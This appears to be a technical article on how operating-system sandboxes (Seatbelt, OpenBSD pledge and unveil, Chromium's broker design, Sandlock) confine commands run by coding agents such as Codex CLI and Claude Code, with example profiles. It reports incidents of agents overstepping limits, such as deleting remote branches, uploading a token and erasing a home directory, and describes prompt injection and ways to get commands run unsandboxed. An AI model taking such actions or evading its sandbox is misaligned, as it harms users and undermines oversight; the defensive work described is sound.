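# How operating-system sandboxes confine the commands of local coding agents

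## What happens when a coding agent runs a command

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, test and repair software. OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI work in a terminal on the developer's computer, where they read and edit project files and run commands. Each command has the permissions of the developer who started the agent, unless something restricts them. On a typical laptop, those permissions cover every personal document, the keys to company servers and the settings of the developer's other programs.

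A sandbox for a local coding agent is a set of limits on what a running process, and every process it starts, can do. The operating system enforces these limits. macOS, Linux and Windows each offer several enforcement mechanisms, or primitives, that a vendor can use to build a sandbox. Most of these primitives predate coding agents and originally served other purposes, and they differ a good deal in what they can restrict.

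### From the model's request to a running process

The model normally runs in a data centre and can only return text, with no access to the developer's machine. A second program, the harness, runs on that machine, passes the conversation to the model and acts on the replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, where each reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. A request to run a shell command is a structured record containing the tool's name, the command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness runs the command, adds its output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

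Suppose a developer opens an agent in `~/work/app`, a JavaScript project (`~` is the developer's home directory), and tells it to fix a bug. After an edit, the model outputs a request to run `npm test`, which uses npm, the usual JavaScript package manager. The harness may first check the request against its rules or ask the user to approve it. If the request is approved, the harness has the operating system start a process, which is a running program with its own memory.

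From here on, the kernel matters more than the harness. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, memory and network hardware. An ordinary process can compute freely in its own memory, but to open or delete a file, start another program or connect to a server, it has to make a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. This is true whichever tool is used. The command `rm`, a Python script that calls `os.remove`, and `find` with its `-delete` option all remove files through the same small family of system calls.

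When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks which user the process belongs to, not whether the program is trustworthy. Every file on Linux has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, three bits set read, write and execute permission for the owner, three for the group, and three for everyone else. The kernel compares the user ID of the process with the owner of the file and applies the three bits that match. The permissions on a private SSH key, which a developer uses to log in to remote servers, usually let only the owner read and write it. They keep out another user of the same computer, but they don't stop a test script started by the owner's agent, because the script's process carries the owner's user ID.

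The script inherits that ID. On Unix-like systems, a program traditionally starts another in two steps. The parent process duplicates itself with the system call `fork` (Linux man-pages, *fork(2)*), and the resulting child process then replaces its program with the new one through a call of the `exec` family. The child receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, it keeps its real user ID when it loads the new program. Loading one of a few specially marked programs, such as `sudo`, does change the effective ID, which lets an ordinary user act as administrator. Windows stores the identity in a process token instead, but there too, Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Codex can do everything its user can do when it has no sandbox.

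Inheritance matters here because `npm test` is never a single process. As npm's *scripts* page sets out, npm looks in the project's `package.json` file for scripts named `pretest`, `test` and `posttest` and hands each line to a shell. It also adds the directory `node_modules/.bin` to the places where the shell looks for programs, npm explains in its page on the run command, so a one-word test script such as `jest` starts a program that came with one of the project's dependencies. The resulting family of processes looks roughly like this:

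```
harness
└─ shell
   └─ npm test
      └─ /bin/sh -c "jest"
         └─ jest (from node_modules)
            ├─ worker process
            └─ worker process
```

npm runs a lot of code that neither the developer nor the model has read. It may also run code that the agent wrote a minute earlier, because an agent that can edit `package.json` can change what `npm test` does.

The harness also has built-in tools for reading and editing files, which run inside its own process instead of taking this route, so the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code describes two separate paths to a user's files. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic's documentation. Codex's sandbox likewise doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent further abilities. Bolin notes that these tools have to supply their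 own guardrails.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by their source. User misuse can be malicious or merely careless, as when a developer tells the agent to get past an annoying check or to run a destructive command the developer does not understand. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Outside attackers reach the agent through files, tools or the network, using conventional exploits or prompt injection. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

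There is a fair amount of evidence of model misbehaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In these cases the model was trying to help but took more initiative than the user intended. Better models may not solve this problem. Anthropic expects them to make fewer plain mistakes but also to find more unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

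Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They found the model at fault in 168 reports, most of which involved no attacker, including 130 that involved a wrong action and 21 that involved prompt injection. In one case, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" didn't escape the character, so it deleted the user's home directory. These numbers are a poor guide to how often each kind of harm occurs, since people report what they notice, and credential theft is easy to miss.

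The categories also overlap in practice. An attacker can talk an employee into pasting a malicious prompt, as Anthropic's staff did to a colleague in an internal exercise, and the attack then arrives as an ordinary user request. The system call that reads an SSH key is the same whether the cause is a careless developer, an overeager model or a stranger's instructions, so a limit the kernel enforces on that call works against all three.

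### Permission prompts and sandboxes

A permission prompt pauses the harness before a command runs so that the user, or more recently a second model, can decide whether to allow it. Whoever decides has to predict the command's effects from its text. A sandbox doesn't require that prediction, because as the command runs, the kernel applies the same limits to every system call its processes make, regardless of the command's text. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page describes the two as separate controls that work together, with the sandbox setting the technical boundary and the approval policy determining when Codex has to stop and ask before crossing it.

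The text of a command is a weak basis for predicting what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build`, the standard Rust build command, in a project with a malicious dependency. The build script reads the user's SSH key and alters the shell configuration, while the prompt shows an innocuous build command. Filters that match command text against a list of patterns have the same weakness, because a rule against `rm` does not stop `os.remove`; 52 of the 290 reports involved a filter of this kind. Prompts also give users little information, since most of those in production show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

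Frequent permission prompts can also make users less attentive. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before every write, shell command and network access. Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each as the number of approvals increased. The company responded with a sandbox built on Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux. Commands run largely without interruption inside it, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

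The 93% and 84% are Anthropic's own usage figures, and its post doesn't give the number of users, the period or the mix of tasks. More importantly, the 93% doesn't separate careless approvals from correct ones. If 95% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 95% of them. The 84% counts interruptions, so it is good evidence that the sandbox made work smoother, but it doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

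A later experiment comes closer than the 93% figure to showing how often people refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked in a prepared environment and, partway through, met one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing prompts with an automatic classifier (which blocked 89% of the same commands), so the rate may well differ for a developer on a live project. The decline fits older research on warnings, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) sums up: displaying a request does not ensure that people understand it, and they pay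 less attention to repeated warnings over time.

According to the same announcement, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They are evidently willing to object, at least when they understand what they are being asked to approve.

The kernel enforcing a sandbox can detect that a process is overwriting a file in the project, but it can't distinguish a good edit from the loss of a week's work, so it permits both. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% involved harm outside the project. The rest, more than half, involved harm inside it, where a coding agent has to be able to write. Another 41 reports described sandboxes that didn't suit the work, for example because they blocked test suites, project builds or access to graphics processors.

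When a sandbox blocks a command, harnesses offer to run it again unsandboxed. The user or a classifier then decides whether to allow the retry, so this design still needs approval prompts for exceptions. According to Anthropic, a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command unsandboxed.

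### A policy for npm test

A small policy is enough to bring out how the primitives differ. The command is `npm test`, started in `~/work/app`, and these limits apply to it and to all its descendants:

- They may read any file that the user may read.
- They may write only inside the workspace, `~/work/app`, and in one temporary directory.
- They may not use the network.

This is close to the default mode that Wiesen describes for Codex and to the sandbox that Anthropic added to Claude Code. Reads stay open because a test run needs files whose locations are hard to list in advance, such as shared libraries, the JavaScript runtime and the developer's npm settings. The temporary directory is included because compilers and test runners keep scratch files outside the project. Such wide reading is tolerable only because the network is closed.

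If one of the project's dependencies is malicious, the tests still run and write a coverage report to the workspace. When the dependency tries to add a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that the user's shell executes whenever a terminal opens, the kernel blocks the write, although the permission bits alone would have allowed it. The dependency can read the SSH key but can't send it to a server. The policy still leaves indirect routes out of the machine, because the hostile process has the key in memory and can copy it into a project file or print it among the test results, which the harness passes to the model.

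Blocking all network connections, including local ones, also breaks the many test suites that start a server on the same machine and connect to it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows a configuration that permits such local connections through a separate setting.

Anyone who wants to express this policy in a given primitive has to ask four things about it:

- Which operations can it name? The policy distinguishes reading from writing and one directory from another. A mechanism that can only switch off whole classes of system calls could close the network, but it could not keep `~/work/app` open for writing and `~/.zshrc` closed.
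- Who may impose it? Agents start commands all day, often for people without administrator rights on their machines. A primitive that demands those rights for every command is of little use, though one that needs them once, at installation, may be acceptable.
- Do child processes inherit it? A limit on npm alone would achieve almost nothing, since jest and its workers do the actual work.
- Can anything loosen it later? If a confined process can lift its own limits with another system call, then so can the malicious dependency. If nothing can lift them, the harness cannot put them on itself and shed them for the next task, and has to apply them afresh to each command it starts.

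## Two earlier designs, in the Chromium browser and OpenBSD

Programmers faced these questions long before coding agents existed. Web browsers constantly run code from strangers, and in the 2000s most ran it with all of the user's rights. Google's engineers addressed this by splitting Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, into several processes, one of which confines the others. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like operating system, gave each program a way to confine itself. In *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, Anderson (2017) gives the common motive that traditional Unix protection no longer covers users' needs, which can be as fine-grained as sharing a single contact.

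### Broker and renderer in Chromium

Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008), in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe how Chromium originally split the browser into two kinds of process. A renderer process does the risky work of parsing HTML, decoding images and running JavaScript. A privileged process, which they call the browser kernel, manages cookies, saved passwords, windows and network connections. The browser kernel is separate from the operating system's kernel. Chromium's later documentation uses "broker" for the privileged process and "target" for any process it confines, so a renderer is one kind of target.

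The attacker in the paper needs little money. A domain name with a valid certificate costs about $5, and the researchers had once drawn a quarter of a million visitors to a site for about $50. They also assume that the attacker knows an unpatched bug that lets a web page run any code inside the renderer. Even then, the browser must keep the user's files and keystrokes safe. Under Chromium's sandbox design document, developers must likewise treat a renderer as malicious once it has got past a few early calls in its main function.

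On Windows, a renderer gives up its rights in stages.

1. The broker sets the policy. It can add rules only before it starts the renderer and cannot change them afterwards.
2. The renderer starts with two process tokens. The token of the process as a whole opens almost nothing. A second one, nearly as powerful as the user's own, works only for the first thread.
3. That thread uses the stronger token to load libraries and initialise itself. Windows touches many resources while loading a program, most of them undocumented and liable to change, so nobody could write a reliable list of them in advance.
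4. The renderer calls a function named `LowerToken`, which throws the stronger token away for good. Files it opened earlier stay open, so it has to close any sensitive ones first.

After that, the renderer has to request nearly everything from the broker. To load a web page, it sends the address to the broker, which checks it before fetching anything. Every renderer can request ordinary web addresses. The broker refuses most renderers' requests for addresses that begin with `file:`, because a compromised renderer could use them to read the disk. Downloads go only to a designated directory, and the broker rejects certain dangerous file names.

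Uploads work differently because the page needs one of the user's files. The broker displays the file picker and treats the user's choice as permission, without a separate confirmation dialog. It records which renderer may upload which file and revokes the permission when that renderer exits.

The broker also avoids interpreting the data it handles. For example, image decoders have often had exploitable bugs, so the broker downloads a site's icon but sends the file to the renderer, which decodes it and returns plain pixels.

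Some code inside the sandbox can't be rewritten to send requests to the broker. For that code, Chromium patches some Windows functions to forward calls to the broker, which checks them against rules such as "read-only access to files matching `c:\temp\app_log\d*.dmp`". If a rule matches, the broker makes the call itself and returns the result. The patches are only for compatibility. Hostile code can bypass them, but the weak token still limits what it can access.

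The token is one of four basic layers on Windows. A job object, which limits a group of processes, stops the renderer from using the clipboard or starting child processes. A separate, invisible desktop stops it from sending messages to the user's other windows. The renderer also runs at the lowest integrity level, a rank that Windows checks before it allows a write. Chromium later added an AppContainer, which blocks network access, among other things. On Linux, Chromium gives the renderer private views of resources such as the file system and the network, and adds a seccomp filter, which blocks system calls by number. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. The sandboxes of today's coding agents use much the same primitives.

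### The vulnerability count and site isolation

To evaluate the design, Barth and colleagues took all 129 security vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008, and classified them by where each would have occurred in Chromium. They placed 87 (67%) in the renderer. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, and so inside the sandbox, 11 in the broker, and five in neither.

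The 70% figure comes from Chromium's designers, who classified bugs in other companies' browsers by where they occurred. It assumes that the sandbox holds. The raw counts are also uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because a single Firefox entry for memory corruption could represent 20 or 30 separate bugs. Still, most of the bugs were easy to classify (a memory error in page layout belongs to the renderer), and a moderate number of mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion that most of the dangerous code was inside the sandbox.

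Anyone designing a harness can learn more from the 11 broker vulnerabilities. Eight came from passing badly checked input to a system call. More sandboxing would not have prevented any of those eight, because some process eventually has to make the call.

A bug that Chromium's developers found before the browser's first release provides a more direct test. An XML document could name an outside file or web address, and the parser would insert its contents into the page. When the developers tried to read a password file this way, the renderer passed on the request unchecked and the broker refused it. When the document named another website, the broker fetched the page.

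That second result followed from a limit the designers had accepted. The broker treated every renderer as representing the whole web, so a compromised one could collect the user's cookies for every site. About ten years later, Chromium's developers narrowed this access with site isolation, which limits each renderer to pages from one site. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) presents the change as a response to the amount of private data that people now keep on websites and to Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that leak data through side effects of how processors work. The broker also checks each request, so a compromised renderer can't simply request another site's data, according to Chromium's *process model and site isolation* page. Chrome has had site isolation on by default for all sites on desktop computers since version 67, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

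### pledge and unveil in OpenBSD

On OpenBSD, a program's author writes the limits into its source code. The system call `pledge` takes a list of promises, each a keyword for one of about three dozen groups of operations. Operations outside the listed groups become unavailable. The first call to `unveil` hides the whole file system except for the path it names, and further calls add more paths.

A program that turns a log into a short report might read its configuration first and then make these calls:

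```
unveil("/var/log/app", "r");
unveil("/tmp/report.txt", "wc");
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath", NULL);
```

The letters stand for reading (`r`), writing (`w`) and creating or removing (`c`). The promises cover basic work on memory and open files (`stdio`) and reading, writing and creating files. Because the list omits the promise `unveil`, the third line also locks the two paths in place.

Suppose an attacker takes over the program through a malformed log entry. If the program then tries to open the user's SSH key, the kernel reports that no such file exists. An attempt to write to the log fails with a "permission denied" error. If the program tries to open a network connection, the kernel kills it with a signal it can't catch, because it lacks the `inet` promise. The attacker can't add promises, because later calls to `pledge` can only reduce what the program may do, according to OpenBSD's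 *pledge(2)* manual page.

The difference between returning an error and killing the program is deliberate. A program told that a path does not exist can handle the problem and carry on, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Unveil*, a page reviewing the feature. By October 2019, 77 of OpenBSD's own programs used `unveil`. Among large third-party programs ported to OpenBSD, the page names only Chrome.

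By default, much of this confinement does not carry over when a program starts another one. A pledged program needs the promise `exec` to start another program, which then runs without any pledge, though according to the manual it "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". The parent can prevent this by listing the new program's initial promises in the second argument of `pledge`, which is `NULL` in the example. `unveil` has no such argument. According to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, the new program starts with no unveiled paths, so the whole file system is visible to it.

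That second argument lets one program impose `pledge` on another. To make this usable, OpenBSD's developers added a promise named `error`, under which a forbidden call fails but the process survives. The announcement quoted in bsdb0y's *openbsd intro to update on pledge* explains that the parent may be wrong about what the new program will do, and gives the example of starting an editor without network access. It also urges extreme caution, because programs leave the results of many system calls unchecked, and one that continues after an unexpected failure may be easier to exploit.

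Capsicum goes further than either call. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (*Capsicum*, 2010) designed it for FreeBSD and tried it on that system's core utilities and on Chromium. A process that enters Capsicum's capability mode can no longer reach anything by a system-wide name, such as a file path. It keeps the files it already has open, each with its own set of rights, for instance to read but not to write. This suits a compression program, which can open its input and output before entering the mode, and a renderer, whose broker can hand it open files. A shell would be nearly useless in this mode, since most of its work is finding programs and files by name.

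### The agent as a browser

Some developers of agent sandboxes now use the browser as their model. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, wrote in July 2026 that coding agents are a bit like web browsers, so their sandbox should follow the process model of a browser tab. On Linux, Sakkinen's sandbox, Landstrip, has a small broker that handles a command's requests to open a local port or connect to an address. The agent and the sandbox are separate programs and separate processes, which Sakkinen considers essential because a flaw in one then doesn't automatically expose the other. Landstrip is young, and Sakkinen reported in the same post hitting a bug every two or three days.

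Paul Kinlan, who works on the web platform at Google, took the idea more literally and built a demo to test whether an agent could work inside a browser. In a post that Willison quotes in *the browser is the sandbox*, Kinlan describes the browser as thirty years of work on running hostile code the moment a user taps a link.

The parallel holds well for the arrangement of processes, with the harness in the role of the broker. The harness picks a policy, starts a process under it and stays outside with the user's full rights, while the command, like a renderer, runs under the limits selected for it. Both designs confine the code whether or not it is trustworthy. Willison (2026) recommends this layout, in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and the code it executes runs inside, and calls it the external sandbox pattern.

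For file access, though, a typical harness does only part of a broker's job. While a command runs, the kernel checks each file access against rules fixed at the start, and the command doesn't send the harness a request for each file. The harness can detect a refusal only from an error in the command's output.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a Linux sandbox for agent commands, comes closer to a true broker. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, and a supervisor process decides the cases that depend on what the command is doing at that moment. When policy depends on the destination host, for instance, the kernel pauses the call that would open the connection. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the command can't swap in a different address after the check. Chromium's broker does essentially the same with a forwarded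 Windows call. Sandlock requires no changes to the command. The supervisor adds about 35 microseconds to a small network round trip, and the sandbox takes about 5 milliseconds to start.

In all ten checks that Wang and Zheng report, the sandbox allowed or refused actions as the policy required. These checks show that the rules work as written, but none involved an attempt to break out. Wang and Zheng also ran Python, Node, make and pytest in the sandbox without modifying them, after granting each its temporary directories. They leave a systematic study of compatibility to later work, but this result answers the objection to the analogy that a broker is only possible when the same team also writes the confined program.

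The analogy also suggests that a harness is likely to have bugs in how it checks the model's requests. In the 2008 count, most of the serious broker flaws came from badly checked requests, and a harness continually takes requests from a model that may be following an attacker's instructions. If one of the harness's built-in file tools resolves a path wrongly, limits on shell commands won't contain the mistake.

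### What a shell needs

A renderer needs almost no rights because its job is narrow. It turns HTML into pixels, and the broker supplies whatever else it needs. The job object that forbids child processes doesn't hinder it. The same limit would stop `npm test`, which starts several child processes, before it ran any tests. Developers also expect an agent to compile code, make Git commits and install packages, and the tools for these tasks all open files in places that their users rarely think about.

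In the 2008 browser, plug-ins such as Flash Player were closer to a shell than the renderer was. They used the camera and microphone, wrote to the disk and updated themselves. Chromium ran them outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, because confining them would have broken existing websites. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could install malware through a flaw in a plug-in. An experimental option put plug-ins inside the sandbox, with a warning that they might become unstable or fail to update. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of the same kind of problem with agent sandboxes, which blocked test suites and builds.

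An agent's sandbox therefore has to be looser than Chromium's, and the policy for `npm test` is looser in that it allows all reads. Among browsers of that period, Internet Explorer 7 had the most similar rule. Its protected mode on Windows Vista kept the browser from writing to the user's files but let it read them. Barth and colleagues objected in 2008 that an attacker could still read confidential documents and send them out. The policy for `npm test` prevents the sending by closing the network, but a developer who opens the network to install a package removes that protection. Chromium's 70% figure is therefore little guide to how well an agent's sandbox would work, because it counts attacks stopped by a sandbox that denied reading as well as writing.

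Timing makes the looseness harder to avoid. A program that limits itself can wait until it has what it needs. A renderer, for example, starts up with strong rights and drops them at a point its programmers chose. An unmodified compiler has no such point, so the harness has to apply the limits before the compiler starts. Those limits must allow for everything that the loader, the language runtime and the compiler itself will touch during the whole run, and whoever writes them usually has to guess at part of it.

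`pledge` depends even more on an author who knows the program. The *pledge* manual page from an earlier OpenBSD release warns that using the call takes at least some study of the interfaces a program uses. This is hard even for OpenBSD's developers, who maintain the kernel, the standard library and the programs together. In version 7.9, released in May 2026, they retired a promise for temporary files in favour of `unveil`. They also added a system call so that the standard library could still open a few files, such as time-zone data, that a program needs but its author never asked for.

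Nobody has that kind of knowledge about an agent's next command, because the agent's behaviour is, as Wang and Zheng write, "generated, not known in advance". In their example, an agent installs a package and then runs tests. The installation needs to use the network and write to `node_modules`, and the tests should be allowed to do neither. If both steps run inside one command, a single fixed policy must allow network access and those writes throughout. Sandlock lets the harness tighten the rules when it sees the test runner start. This helps with honest programs, but Wang and Zheng point out that a hostile one can rename or reimplement a tool to avoid recognition. They therefore treat the command's name only as a hint for tightening the rules, never as the security boundary.

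OpenBSD's own calls could not enforce the full `npm test` policy either. A harness there could block network access by starting the shell with a list of promises that leaves out `inet`. But it would lose the rule about where the tests may write, because the new program starts without its parent's unveiled paths. This is deliberate. The manual page describes `unveil` as protection for the program that calls it, and calls hiding parts of the file system from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept", since programs behave badly when their files vanish. An agent's sandbox hides files from programs that were not written with it in mind.

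A harness could also limit itself, since its developers know what it does. Sandlock offers a mode for this, in which an agent program gives up file and network rights after starting. But child processes inherit those limits, so a harness that must later start a compiler can give up only the rights that no command will ever need. The developers of Pi, one of the eleven harnesses whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, decline to build a partial sandbox into the harness process because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Their objection doesn't apply to limits that the kernel places on a separate process, as in the sandboxes of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

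The deepest difference between Chromium and a coding agent's harness is how they handle output from the sandbox. Chromium's broker copies a renderer's pixels to the screen without interpreting them, whereas a harness passes a command's output to a model that may follow instructions in it. If a hostile dependency prints an instruction among the test results, the model may ask to run a command outside the sandbox or use a tool that was never inside it. Site isolation has no counterpart here either. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems (2026)* notes that an agent's successive tool calls share the model's context, the running text it works from, and finds no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it studied. The paper proposes giving each tool call only the data it needs. Wang and Zheng suggest a similar separation for commands, with untrusted content handled in a stage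 that has no network access. Both proposals require someone to decide beforehand which data belongs together. Browsers make that division by site address, but coding tasks seldom come with such a division.

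## Seatbelt profiles on macOS

Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI can all confine commands on a Mac with Seatbelt, the sandbox that Apple builds into macOS. A profile, a short text in a special-purpose language, lists what a process may do. The kernel applies it to that process and everything it starts. A profile for the whole `npm test` policy takes about a dozen lines, and applying it requires no administrator rights. However, Apple has deprecated the command that harnesses use to apply profiles and has published little about the profile language.

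### Access checks inside the kernel

Seatbelt builds on research done for FreeBSD. *New approaches to operating system security extensibility* (Watson, 2012) describes the TrustedBSD Mandatory Access Control Framework, which lets a separate policy module add access rules to the kernel. Before opening a file or delivering a signal, for example, the kernel calls the module, which can deny the operation.

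Apple also considered a rival design that intercepts system calls as they enter the kernel and checks their arguments. Watson had shown that a program can beat such a check by swapping a file path after the check approves it, much like the address swap that Sandlock guards against. A check deeper in the kernel avoids this race because it applies to the file the kernel has found. Apple accepted this argument and shipped the framework in Mac OS X Leopard in 2007.

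Apple's policy module for the Mandatory Access Control framework is closed source. Apple called it Seatbelt in Mac OS X Leopard, and developers kept using that name after Apple reworked the module and renamed it Sandbox. Apple first applied it to network services and to code that handles untrusted data. The video decoder in iChat, for instance, could only compute and exchange messages with its host process. Their developers knew what these programs needed to do, as with the OpenBSD utilities that use `pledge`.

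The program that sets up the sandbox uses a library to compile the profile's text into a compact binary form, which keeps the compiler out of the kernel. The kernel stores the compiled profile in a label on the process's credentials, the record that also contains its user ID. From then on, the policy module checks the label whenever the process attempts an operation that the profile covers.

*SandBlaster* (Deaconescu, Deshotels and colleagues, 2016) describes the binary form of the profiles, based on reverse engineering those on iPhones, which run a closely related kernel. Each operation, such as reading a file, has its own chain of tests. A test that matches leads to a decision or to a further test. If nothing in the chain for `file-read*` matches, the search falls back to the more general `file*` and then to the profile's default. These chains can be long, with 507 nodes in the one for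 reading file data in the iOS 7.1.2 profile for third-party apps.

Watson writes that the module is meant to check only the first access to a file, such as opening it, and not each later read or write. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* points out that a process can therefore keep using files it opened before the limits took effect, as on Windows, so a harness has to avoid passing its own open files to a command.

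Child processes inherit the profile, so `git`, package managers and test runners that Codex starts all run under the same limits, according to OpenAI. Gas Town's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026), written for a project that runs groups of coding agents, says that child processes can't escape the inherited profile.

### A profile for npm test

The profile language, which researchers call SBPL (Sandbox Profile Language), is a dialect of Scheme, so each rule is a list in parentheses. A semicolon starts a comment. The following profile expresses the `npm test` policy.

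```
(version 1)
(deny default)                        ; refuse what no rule allows

(allow process-exec)                  ; load the shell, npm and jest
(allow process-fork)                  ; create child processes
(allow signal (target same-sandbox))  ; stop its own workers
(allow sysctl-read)                   ; read system information
(allow mach-host*)                    ; count the processors

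(allow file-read*)                    ; read what the user may read
(allow file-write*                    ; write only in these places
    (subpath (param "WORKSPACE"))
    (subpath (param "TMP"))
    (literal "/dev/null"))
```

The developer, or a harness, could save this as `npm-test.sb` and apply it with `sandbox-exec`, a command that comes with macOS:

```
mkdir -p /private/tmp/npm-test
TMPDIR=/private/tmp/npm-test sandbox-exec -f npm-test.sb \
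    -D WORKSPACE="$HOME/work/app" \
    -D TMP=/private/tmp/npm-test \
    npm test
```

Each rule has a decision, one or more operations and, optionally, filters. An asterisk in an operation's name covers a family of operations, so `file-write*` includes creating and deleting files as well as changing their contents. The filter `subpath` matches a directory and everything below it, `literal` matches one exact path, and `regex` matches a pattern. A rule with several filters applies when any one of them matches. The `-D` options fill in the profile's parameters, so the same profile text works for every project.

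The temporary directory appears as `/private/tmp/npm-test` because `/tmp` on a Mac is a link to `/private/tmp`. Setting `TMPDIR` to this path makes programs that use the variable put their scratch files there.

No rule covers network access, so `(deny default)` blocks it. A write to `~/.zshrc` matches none of the three write filters, so `(deny default)` blocks that too, and the program gets the error "Operation not permitted".

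The hard part of writing a profile is finding the small rules it needs. Gas Town found that without the `mach-host*` rule, Node.js reported a machine with no processors, so npm ran its tasks one at a time. Nothing failed outright, so a user would have noticed only that the tests were slow. A working setup may need further rules, for example to control the terminal.

*Seatbelt Sandboxer*, from the security company Trail of Bits, is a set of instructions for agents that write profiles. It recommends starting with a profile that allows almost nothing, running the program, adding a rule for whatever breaks, and repeating. It also recommends separate profiles for subcommands that do different work, such as building a site and serving it. Chromium's developers work in a similar way, but when they find a blocked operation, they can also rewrite the code or have the broker perform the operation.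 Someone confining an unmodified npm usually has to either allow the operation or accept the failure.

### Rule order and exceptions

Suppose the developer also wants to keep the tests from altering the repository's `.git` directory. One way is to add a line at the end of the profile:

```
(deny file-write* (subpath (param "GIT_DIR")))
```

A write to `.git/config` now matches both the earlier rule, which allows writes in the workspace, and the new rule, which denies them in part of it. Seatbelt applies the later rule, so the exception has to come after the rule it narrows.

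The evidence that later rules override earlier ones is indirect. Deaconescu and colleagues print a profile that first denies reading `/bin/secret.txt` and then allows reading everything in `/bin`. In the intermediate form of that profile, which they also print, the test for `/bin` comes first, and a kernel that followed that sequence would allow the read. However, they describe the secret file as protected, which would mean that the earlier rule wins. Production code in *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3*, a third-party package whose Seatbelt code appears to derive from Codex's, also suggests that later rules win. It puts rules that deny reading after a rule that may allow reading everywhere, where they would have no effect if earlier rules won. When safety depends on an exception, it is best to test it on the Mac that will use it.

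Another way to write an exception is to build it into the rule that grants access. *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3* does this for protected paths, producing a rule of this form:

```
(allow file-write*
  (require-all
    (subpath (param "WRITABLE_ROOT_0"))
    (require-not (literal (param "WRITABLE_ROOT_0_EXCLUDED_0")))
    (require-not (subpath (param "WRITABLE_ROOT_0_EXCLUDED_0")))))
```

`require-all` requires every condition to hold, and `require-not` reverses a condition. The rule therefore allows writes inside the workspace except at the excluded path or below it. According to a comment in the code, the `literal` line is needed because `subpath` alone leaves a gap when a command creates the protected directory for the first time, for example with `mkdir .codex`. Otherwise, `subpath` should already cover the directory itself.

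### How Codex and Gemini CLI supply profiles

Codex passes `sandbox-exec` a profile that matches the sandbox mode the user has selected, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It uses the option `-p`, which takes the profile's text directly instead of a file. The code in *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3* gives a good idea of how a harness can generate that text for each command:

1. It takes the current policy and works out which directories are writable and which paths inside them are protected. It resolves links in these paths where it can, so that the profile contains the real locations.
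2. It joins a fixed base profile with rules for reading, writing and the network. If the user has blocked reading with patterns such as `**/*.env`, it translates them into regular expressions, because Seatbelt doesn't understand that notation. It also denies deleting the matching files.
3. It passes most directories as parameters. A folder with a bracket or quotation mark in its name therefore can't change the rules.
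4. It starts `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec` with the profile, the parameters and the command. The full path stops an attacker from substituting a fake `sandbox-exec` elsewhere on the search path.

The resulting call looks like this:

```
/usr/bin/sandbox-exec -p "...profile text..." \
    -DWRITABLE_ROOT_0=/Users/sam/work/app \
    -DWRITABLE_ROOT_0_EXCLUDED_0=/Users/sam/work/app/.git \
    -- npm test
```

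Because the harness generates a new profile for every command, a change of mode affects the next command and leaves running ones alone.

Gemini CLI comes with ready-made profiles, and the user picks one through the environment variable `SEATBELT_PROFILE`. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* lists six:

| Profile | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| `permissive-open` | Writes confined to the project, broad reading | Open |
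| `permissive-proxied` | Limits on writing | Through a proxy |
| `restrictive-open` | "Strict restrictions" | Open |
| `restrictive-proxied` | "Strict restrictions" | Through a proxy |
| `strict-open` | Limits on reading and writing | Open |
| `strict-proxied` | Limits on reading and writing | Through a proxy |

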